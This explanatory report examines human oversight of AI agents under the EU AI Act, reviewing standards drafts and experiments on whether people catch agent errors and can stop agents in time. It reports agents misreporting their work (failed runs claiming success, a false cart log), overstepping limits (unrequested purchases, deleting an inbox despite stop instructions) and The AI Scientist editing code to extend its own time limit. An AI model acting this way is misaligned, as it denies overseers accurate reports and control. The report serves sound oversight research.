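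Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body DIN published on 7 August 2026 for comments until 7 October. Many guides are out of date and still cite prEN 18229-1 for human oversight. In February 2026 that draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By May, the version in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging.

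According to its table of contents, DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers several problems that arise in cars and control rooms, including overload, how quickly a person has to react, and cases where real-time intervention is not technically possible. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on reaching a safe state.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three kinds: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The hiring company's recruiter could do all three by checking a sample of rejections every Friday, responding to warnings, and watching decisions as they appear. An alert would not help with silent faults, and a Friday review would find a wrongly rejected applicant only after the rejection had gone out. That delay may be acceptable in hiring, since the company can still apologise and invite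 the person, but it would not be for an agent that approves drug doses.

One clause is titled "Testing for automation bias". It shares a page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it cannot contain a detailed protocol. It is also unclear from the title whether the provider has to run trials with people, or how many mistakes those people would have to catch. If the clause requires such trials, it could change how providers prepare for Article 14 more than anything in the article itself.

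The standard may change before it becomes official, and its approval is not guaranteed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, under exceptional measures from October 2025, the standards organisations can publish key AI Act standards without a final formal vote if the vote after the comment period is positive. A related draft on quality management failed to win enough support in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

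Outsiders also have trouble following the work, because the projects are subject to confidentiality rules and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters more for oversight than for, say, a file format, because how many mistakes an overseer may miss is partly a political choice.

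### Spain's "forced error" mode

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has made the clearest official suggestion for a user test. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer switches this mode on and records whether the people who will oversee the system catch the errors.

In one AESIA example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose to a doctor, who has to notice the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system proposes how much public aid a family should receive, and the official has to spot an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. Both exercises cover most of the chain of oversight, since feeling that something is wrong is not enough.

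The mode works only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could hurt somebody. AESIA wants deployers to run the exercise before they start using the system, and as training. This is a sensible way to handle the split between provider and deployer, because the provider builds the tool once and each deployer uses it with its own staff, cases and workload.

However, the guide is not binding, and AESIA says only that a system "may" include the mode. The guide doesn't specify how many participants or planted mistakes to use, how many false alarms are acceptable or what score counts as a pass. A company could plant one obvious mistake, watch the recruiter find it and record the exercise as a success.

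AESIA's other main recommendation is more doubtful. For high-risk systems, it generally prefers that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. This prevents harm if the person checks properly, but it makes approval fatigue more likely. A deployer that follows this advice therefore has more reason to use the forced error mode.

The European Commission's draft guidelines only cover which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. ISO and its partner organisation IEC are also preparing a guidance document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but it is not one of the EU's harmonised standards.

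A company could also follow either of the main voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States without measuring how many mistakes its overseers catch. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's more general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes.

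### Checklists, experiments and false reassurance

If the final standard does not require user trials, most providers will probably use a checklist. Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end, because it could also specify the overseer's skills, shift length and much else.

Their more serious worry is that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. When an auditor reviews the system afterward, the company can explain its choice of dashboard, training and staffing so that each sounds like the best available. The hiring company, for example, could say that one recruiter is enough because the agent is so accurate. That might be true, but the auditor would have no result to check it against.

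In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for an algorithm's mistakes onto the person who was supposed to catch them.

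Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. If the evidence did not support the oversight, the agency could not cite that oversight as a safeguard.

*TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions overly optimistic, and warns that accepting them uncritically can harm individuals.

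Green's criticism applies to some parts of the AI Act more than others. The Act also has requirements for data quality, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements. An inaccurate hiring agent should fail the accuracy requirement before anyone considers whether a recruiter would catch its mistakes. But the criticism applies when a provider accepts a remaining risk because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. If nobody has tested whether the person catches them, the provider has no good basis for calling the risk acceptable.

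Cost is the main objection to demanding such evidence from everyone. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for all high-risk systems because it is so expensive. Langer and colleagues add that one study may not support a reliable conclusion. Small companies would find such testing especially hard.

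The burden depends heavily on who runs the test. If a provider recruits 30 recruiters for half a day each, the test takes 15 working days of their time. For a provider with 300 customers, that is 24 minutes per customer, plus the work of designing and analysing the study. A small company that has built its own hiring agent and employs one recruiter could not find 30 overseers among its staff. It would need a less demanding method, or a platform whose developer had already tested the interface.

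Test results also depend on context, which is a harder problem than cost. Langer and colleagues point out that overseeing an agent in real time requires sustained attention, while overseeing hiring or lending may require ethical judgement. A good result with experienced recruiters in a large company is therefore weak evidence that a shop manager who hires two people a year would do well. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standards could instead refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, or include a checklist that psychologists have verified. Either would be cheaper than testing every system and better than a list that repeats Article 14. But research on other systems cannot reveal a flaw in a specific dashboard, such as hiding the second page of a CV.

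The Act allows a compromise, because oversight measures only have to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A standard could require a full user trial from providers whose agents take consequential actions on their own and who rely on a person to catch mistakes. Their customers would then run a short forced-error exercise with their own staff. Providers of simpler tools could use a checklist. This approach would miss some bad interfaces, particularly in small companies, but it would require evidence where a provider's safety case depends most on the overseer.

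## Do people notice when an AI agent goes wrong?

Researchers have begun running experiments much like Spain's forced-error exercise. They give people an AI agent or its work to check, include some mistakes, and count how many people catch. In most of these experiments, people caught roughly 40% to 60% of the mistakes that triggered no warning, and they were often about as confident when they missed a mistake as when they caught one.

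### Code that passes its checks

The most detailed evidence comes from the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

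Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total should have been zero.

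The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent fault.

| What the participant did | Silent faults (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by inspecting and editing the code directly. The largest drop was between the first two rows. People checked the agent's work, but many of their checks were too general to find anything. An interface could help by listing the requirements that the automatic checks don't cover, although the researchers did not test this.

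More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a certifier who recruited people because they often use agents could still end up with poor overseers.

The choice of fault mattered even more. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so a provider that chose its own test faults could largely determine its score.

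Participants also improved after the researchers showed them their results for the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised more of the faults, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Overseers who expect planted mistakes will probably do better in a test than at work.

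### Alertness after a visible failure

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

This evidence is weak, and the researchers call it suggestive. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and even if each task counted as an independent trial, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 41%. Participants also caught silent faults about equally often before and after their first visible failure (39% and 40%).

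If the effect is real, it would help the refund company only a little. Its agent makes about 200 decisions between wrong refunds, so an employee who had just caught one would have plenty of time to relax before the next.

### Confidence in wrong judgements

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They missed 43 silent faults and rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of those cases (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

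Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded. But the ratings did not show which participants checked more thoroughly. An overseer's rating might therefore help that person decide when to look again, but a certifier could not use it to compare overseers.

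*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. Participants saw a short program with an AI-written assertion and judged whether the assertion was right.

The programmers recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions (their hit rate) and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones (their false-alarm rate). Someone who was only guessing would have the same rate for both, so the programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. But they were about equally confident, at roughly 4 out of 5, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect.

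Each participant saw some assertions with an AI-written explanation and some without one. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Those that left out a condition or added one that wasn't there led to worse judgements than accurate explanations did. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The assertions came from older models, and judging one line is simpler than supervising an agent. Even so, the result gives providers reason to doubt that they can fix a confusing dashboard by having the agent explain itself.

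### Gaze, heart rate and time

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. The researchers could therefore check whether they could tell from this data who was supervising well.

The sensor data mostly did not distinguish people who fixed a silent fault from those who missed it. Across all participants, those who fixed the fault moved their eyes from point to point less often. But the 16 people who fixed a fault in one task and missed one in another settled their gaze on new points more often in the task where they succeeded. None of the watch's measurements reliably distinguished success from failure, and the glasses' pulse sensor was too noisy to use.

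Driver monitoring mainly checks where a person is looking. Most of these programmers were visibly working on the code, often running extra checks, when they missed the fault, so a certifier would have learned little from a similar gaze test about which of them would find it.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants caught the silent fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so a long task does not prove careful supervision. But a very short one is still informative. If the refund employee approves large payments after two seconds each, the company can tell from the timing alone that something is wrong.

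Software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could flag the most careful overseers. Participants who fixed a fault spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

### A redesigned action trace

If people miss faults because the action trace is long and tedious, a better trace might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for an agent that uses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

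In the first study, participants used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

The researchers tried three new displays in the second study and combined the best features in the third. The final version listed the task's requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old trace and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

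| | Old trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, which follow from the researchers' published averages, show that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, and that the new trace did not help this group catch any more errors.

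With so few people, these results are very uncertain. The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 13 percentage points worse to 21 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of four points, the researchers would have needed about 1,700 judgements with each trace, or more than 400 people each judging four answers per trace.

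The finding about speed is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero improvement. The rise in participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer is somewhat more certain, but its interval only just excludes zero and it is based on 11 wrong acceptances with each trace. A clearer trace may save time without improving detection, but these results don't show that it makes no difference to detection.

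Confidence may have risen because the researchers, who prepared the new display by hand, followed the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent had wrongly reported that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two traces.

### What people like and what helps them

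The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues lets us compare preference and performance directly. Participants judged answers with each of the three new displays, and could always open the full trace. Then they ranked the three displays and the full trace from 1 (best) to 4.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer | Rank for preference | Rank for help with checking |
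|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Text with links to evidence | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Among the three new displays, participants preferred the ones they performed better with, although each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants liked the full trace least but thought it would help them most with checking, so an interface can be annoying and still contain the detail an overseer needs.

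Participants did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a web page, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a wider gap between how people felt and how well they protected themselves. In this preregistered study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

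One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the seven unrequested ones. A second group decided only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. These included all seven unrequested actions, and the group blocked 54% of them. A third group set rules in advance for each kind of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and blocked only 40% (97 of 245). Participants in all three groups felt well in control.

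The rules themselves did little harm, since only 15 unrequested actions went through automatically. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment cannot show why this group approved so much more than the others.

Not every approval was a mistake, though. In the group that made every decision, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some probably thought it was a good idea. Only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that they were travelling. A test of oversight would need faults that the overseer would clearly want to stop.

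*AgentGUI* (2026) tested an interface for following long-running agents. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, with 93% accuracy using the new interface and 80% using an existing dashboard. They also reported less effort with the new interface. This result is useful because people need to understand a trace before they can judge it, but participants had to find information, not notice that something was wrong.

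### A display that helped people find errors

At least one experiment did find an interface that improved detection. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students checked AI-written solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that presented the same reasoning step by step, as lines of simple code or as a diagram. These displays used matching colours for each quantity and always kept the problem in view.

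Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive displays. They did best with the diagram, though the differences between the three interactive displays could be due to chance.

These percentages can mislead because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as incorrect without reading any would have scored 90%, higher than students scored with the best display. Zhou and colleagues also asked students to identify the step where the error occurred, which is much harder to guess. The success rate on this task rose from 66% with plain text to 85% with the diagram, which is good evidence that the diagram helped.

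The maths displays may have worked better than the redesigned trace because they showed students everything they needed. Someone checking a web agent may also need a page that the agent never opened. Another possible reason is that the maths displays only organised the evidence, while the trace marked requirements as met. A refund dashboard could follow the maths example by putting the customer's claim next to the warehouse record, highlighting the same item in both, and leaving out any tick that depends on the agent's own judgement.

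### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Many websites use "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied whether people protect themselves better when an agent uses the website for them. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern, and participants did not know that the study was about dark patterns.

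Supervised agents avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone. For example, they avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people alone. Both groups always avoided four of the patterns, and supervised agents did worse on the other two, including forced registration (25% compared with 40%). Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one or two people could change these percentages considerably.

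The improvement does not prove that people noticed the manipulation. Many participants stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided the trap without identifying it. This strategy is sensible, but it does not protect them when the agent behaves as expected on a manipulative page. Operator may also have avoided some of the traps itself.

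Supervision also seems to have narrowed people's attention. Participants said they noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. That difference could be chance, but the interviews support it. Several people looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page.

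The participants watched recorded videos that they could pause or skip, so the experiment shows what they noticed and accepted, but not whether they could have taken over a live agent in time. The main lesson for a certifier is that an overseer may need to see the options an agent rejected as well as the one it chose.

### Would professionals do better at work?

Most research on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 experienced developers. None of the experiments described here followed professional overseers through weeks of normal work.

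Professionals may do better, since they know their subject and skill clearly helped in the programming experiment. They also have more to lose. One participant in that experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort.

But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they supervised an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew, and one almost stopped reviewing its work under pressure to deliver. The agent's displayed reasoning helped only if people could keep up with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who rely on tests in this way would miss the silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me*.

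Faults are also far more common in these experiments than in most jobs. A third of the programming tasks had a silent fault, and half of the answers in the redesigned-trace study were wrong, compared with one in 200 of the refund agent's decisions. Since people are worse at noticing rare faults, the employee might well catch a smaller share than the participants did.

### When a failed run ends with a claim of success

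A company could try to spare its overseers some of this work by having the agent report its own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such reports are by running an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model on 361 computer tasks. The agent fully solved 290 of them. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter. No run ended with the agent declaring failure, although it had a command for doing so.

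The agent's claims of success were almost uninformative. It solved 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of those where it claimed success (267 of 331). A green "completed" label on a dashboard would therefore have given an overseer practically no extra reason to trust the result.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. The reasoning text often contained signs of trouble. One failed run included the words "Wait, I've been going in circles" but still ended with a claim of success. Such phrases appeared in 59 of the 71 failures but also in 131 of the 290 successes, so an overseer who stopped every run containing one would have interrupted more than two good runs for each bad one.

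An agent's self-reports can mislead people even when the correct information is available. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two. The participant believed the log, although the cart was visible in the browser.

One part of the agent that Kumar and colleagues tested was more reliable. This separate stage checked whether a task was possible before the agent started it. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. Providers may therefore get better reports from a dedicated check than from asking an agent whether it has succeeded.

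Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that works from outside the agent. It tracks signs such as repeated screens, unusual delays and phrases like "not working". It detected 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and gave a false alarm in 6.6% of successful runs. At the same rates, the refund company's employee would get about 26 false alarms a day, and the alarm would catch, on average, less than one of the two wrong refunds.

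The alarm is certified only for its false-alarm rate. With the setting used here, there is 95% confidence that it interrupts no more than 10% of successful runs, as long as the tasks remain similar. The certificate doesn't cover how many failures the alarm detects, and the alarm is weakest when an agent fails quickly and without visible struggle.

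## Can people stop or correct an agent in time?

An overseer who notices that an agent is going wrong still has to stop or correct it in time. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies in a study of 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions than how well they corrected the ones they could see.

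Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to intervene when such an action occurred did not improve as much. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they recognized that their judgement was needed.

A certifier should therefore measure both how often problems arise and what share of them people correct. Suppose one dashboard cuts the refund agent's mistakes from two a day to one, and the employee corrects 30% of them. With another, the agent still makes two a day, but the employee corrects 60%. The first leaves 0.7 uncorrected mistakes a day and the second 0.8, so the dashboard with the lower correction rate is slightly safer.

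Correction is not always the step where oversight fails. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed most of the silent faults they recognised, but they were working on finished code that did not change while they thought. A running agent may keep acting while someone decides how to correct it.

### Reviewing the plan

The earliest control is a plan that the agent shows before it starts, and people seem to engage with these plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections presumably express a preference rather than catch a mistake, but a user who rejects a plan has probably read it.

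An agent can make mistakes while following a sensible plan, and a flawed plan can look right. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. Agents can also drift from their earlier decisions. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

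Some evidence suggests that early correction works best. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tested software that watches a coding agent and redirects it. In all 244 runs that the software turned from failure into success, it first intervened in the first third of the run. This doesn't prove that later corrections are useless, because early interventions may also have failed in other runs. In the same study, a version that gave advice at regular intervals sometimes rescued slightly more runs, but it spoiled many more that would otherwise have succeeded.

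### What a 97% approval rate means

Unlike a stop button, an approval prompt keeps the agent from acting until the person answers, but approval fatigue makes this protection less effective. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and believes that many do so by reflex.

The 97% figure alone cannot establish that. The refund agent's decisions are right 99.5% of the time, so a perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of them. Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing what share of requests should have been refused, and nobody knows that for real sessions. The time people take is a little more informative. In Yan's simulated day of emails and purchases, people who had to decide on all 18 actions spent a total of 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to read a sentence about a lounge pass, but not to check a refund against a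 warehouse record.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

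The overlap between the testers and the automated check is more worrying than either figure. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check also blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). People used as a second line of defence behind the software would have added least where it failed. The 5% is imprecise because it comes from only six refusals, but it doesn't support the hope that people and software make different mistakes.

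People may do better at work than these testers did, because the testers were not working on their own projects, knew that someone was evaluating them, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop after 50 prompts, since the people who got through that many may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused safe commands, and it was arguing for its own product, which it had decided to switch on by default. Even so, a result as low as 13.6% would have to improve a lot before approval prompts became a strong safeguard.

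### Switching the prompts off

Many users stop seeing approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. A certifier who tested only the default settings would miss the interface that many experienced users have.

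Experienced users stopped the agent in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if agents that run without approval get into trouble more often, or if experienced users give them harder tasks. People also interrupt for different reasons. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had got what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Interruption counts also don't measure how many faults occurred without an interruption.

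Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

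In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead people to block more of the unrequested actions, even though fewer prompts might make each one easier to take seriously.

Some harm isn't visible in any single prompt. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* argues that users authorise individual operations, while the consequences build up in the overall outcome. If the refund agent pays the same customer €40 ten times, each payment may look reasonable and fall below the approval limit. The employee would need to see the running total of €400, which a list of separate requests doesn't show.

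### Taking part in every step

Sabouri and colleagues tried a more demanding form of oversight with Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains the step and can show the formula and cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct only that step, or start a new branch from it without changing the original.

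Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With Pista, participants explained more fully what the agent had done. Some described problems they thought they would otherwise have missed, such as a formatting decision that one person would never have thought to check.

The measured benefits were smaller than these accounts suggest. Sessions with Pista turned up an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 with the other version, and the count includes issues that the software itself pointed out. Participants met 53% of the requirements of a five-part task with Pista and 50% without it. The researchers did not plant faults, so the share of the agent's mistakes that either group caught is unknown. One participant also trusted Pista enough to feel less need to check thoroughly, so a feature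 that lets people inspect each step may lead some of them to check less.

The study's most useful lesson for a certifier is that an undo function can make people more willing to intervene, as well as letting them repair damage afterwards. In an earlier trial with eight people, five hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict the later effects of a correction. After the researchers added branches, 15 of the 16 participants in the main study used them.

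Step-by-step participation suits a spreadsheet that someone will have to defend. It would make little sense for 400 refunds a day, because the employee would in effect be back to approving each one.

### Taking over from a running agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded when people step in of their own accord. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with a web agent that they could pause or override. People intervened to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to help the agent with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus. Some stopped the agent before it reached a point where it had previously failed.

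The researchers sorted the participants into four styles.

| Style | How people intervened | What they would need from an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | An alarm, since they are probably not watching |
| Hands-on | Often, passing control back and forth | Quick switching in both directions |
| Collaborative | Selectively and early, then handed control back | An agent that registers what the person changed |
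| Takeover | Rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves | A clear account of what is done and what is not |

The last column is inferred from the styles, and Huq and colleagues did not test it. Their four groups, with 20 people in total, are also too small to show how common each style is. But the groups suggest that an interface that suits one careful overseer can fail another.

Huq and colleagues trained models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would intervene. Users intervened at about one step in eight, so a model that always predicted "continue" would be right 87.5% of the time but would never predict an intervention. The researchers therefore also scored the timing of each prediction, with a penalty for false alarms that grew with the square of their distance from the real intervention. Trained models predicted interventions 61–63% more accurately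 than the same kinds of model without the training, and users rated agents that could predict interventions 37% more useful.

Such an agent could ask for help at better moments and spare people some pointless prompts. However, it learns from when people actually intervene, which may not be when they should. If the refund employee keeps overlooking missing return records, a model trained on that employee's behaviour will learn to overlook them too. Huq and colleagues also left the hands-off users, who most need a reminder, out of the training data.

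Taking over is harder still when the person can only talk to the agent. A driver who turns the wheel overrides the car directly, but an overseer who types a correction depends on the agent to interpret it. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found this unreliable. One said that an agent given new directions "doesn't get back on track", so the developer stops it, rewrites the instructions and starts again. The developer then has to repeat the review, because the agent may have changed other things while fixing the first one. The time needed for a correction includes all these steps, so a test that stops timing when the overseer presses "pause" will understate it.

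### What happens after someone presses stop

Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Both instructions were text for the model to interpret, so neither was a control in the engineering sense. A stop control that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox works regardless of how the model interprets instructions.

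The agent also must not be able to tamper with the control. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, in which experiments ran past their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Even a reliable stop takes time. The number of further actions an agent completes after a fault becomes visible is roughly:

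further actions = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + delay of the control) + actions already sent

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten files a second. If the overseer notices after 8 seconds, decides in 4, and the control takes 3 seconds to work, the agent deletes 150 files. An instant control would save only 30 of them, while limiting the agent to one deletion a second would save 135. The refund agent is so slow that it would probably make no further payment in those 15 seconds, but the wrong payment may already be at the bank. A faster button would barely help there, and a delay before the money leaves would help much more.

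Agents also hand work to other agents. The refund agent might pass approved payments to a payment agent and queries to a messaging agent. If the stop button halts only the refund agent, the other two keep working through their queues, and the dashboard may show "stopped" while money is still going out. The stop has to reach every agent that was handed work, including any that those agents have started.

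An immediate stop can also leave work half done. For example, the agent may have marked an order as refunded but not yet sent the money. Engineers can group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but only within systems they control. They can't make a bank, an airline and an email server cancel their steps together. Restarting the agent may also cause it to repeat a payment if it has no record of whether the first one went through.

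### Undo, and actions that have none

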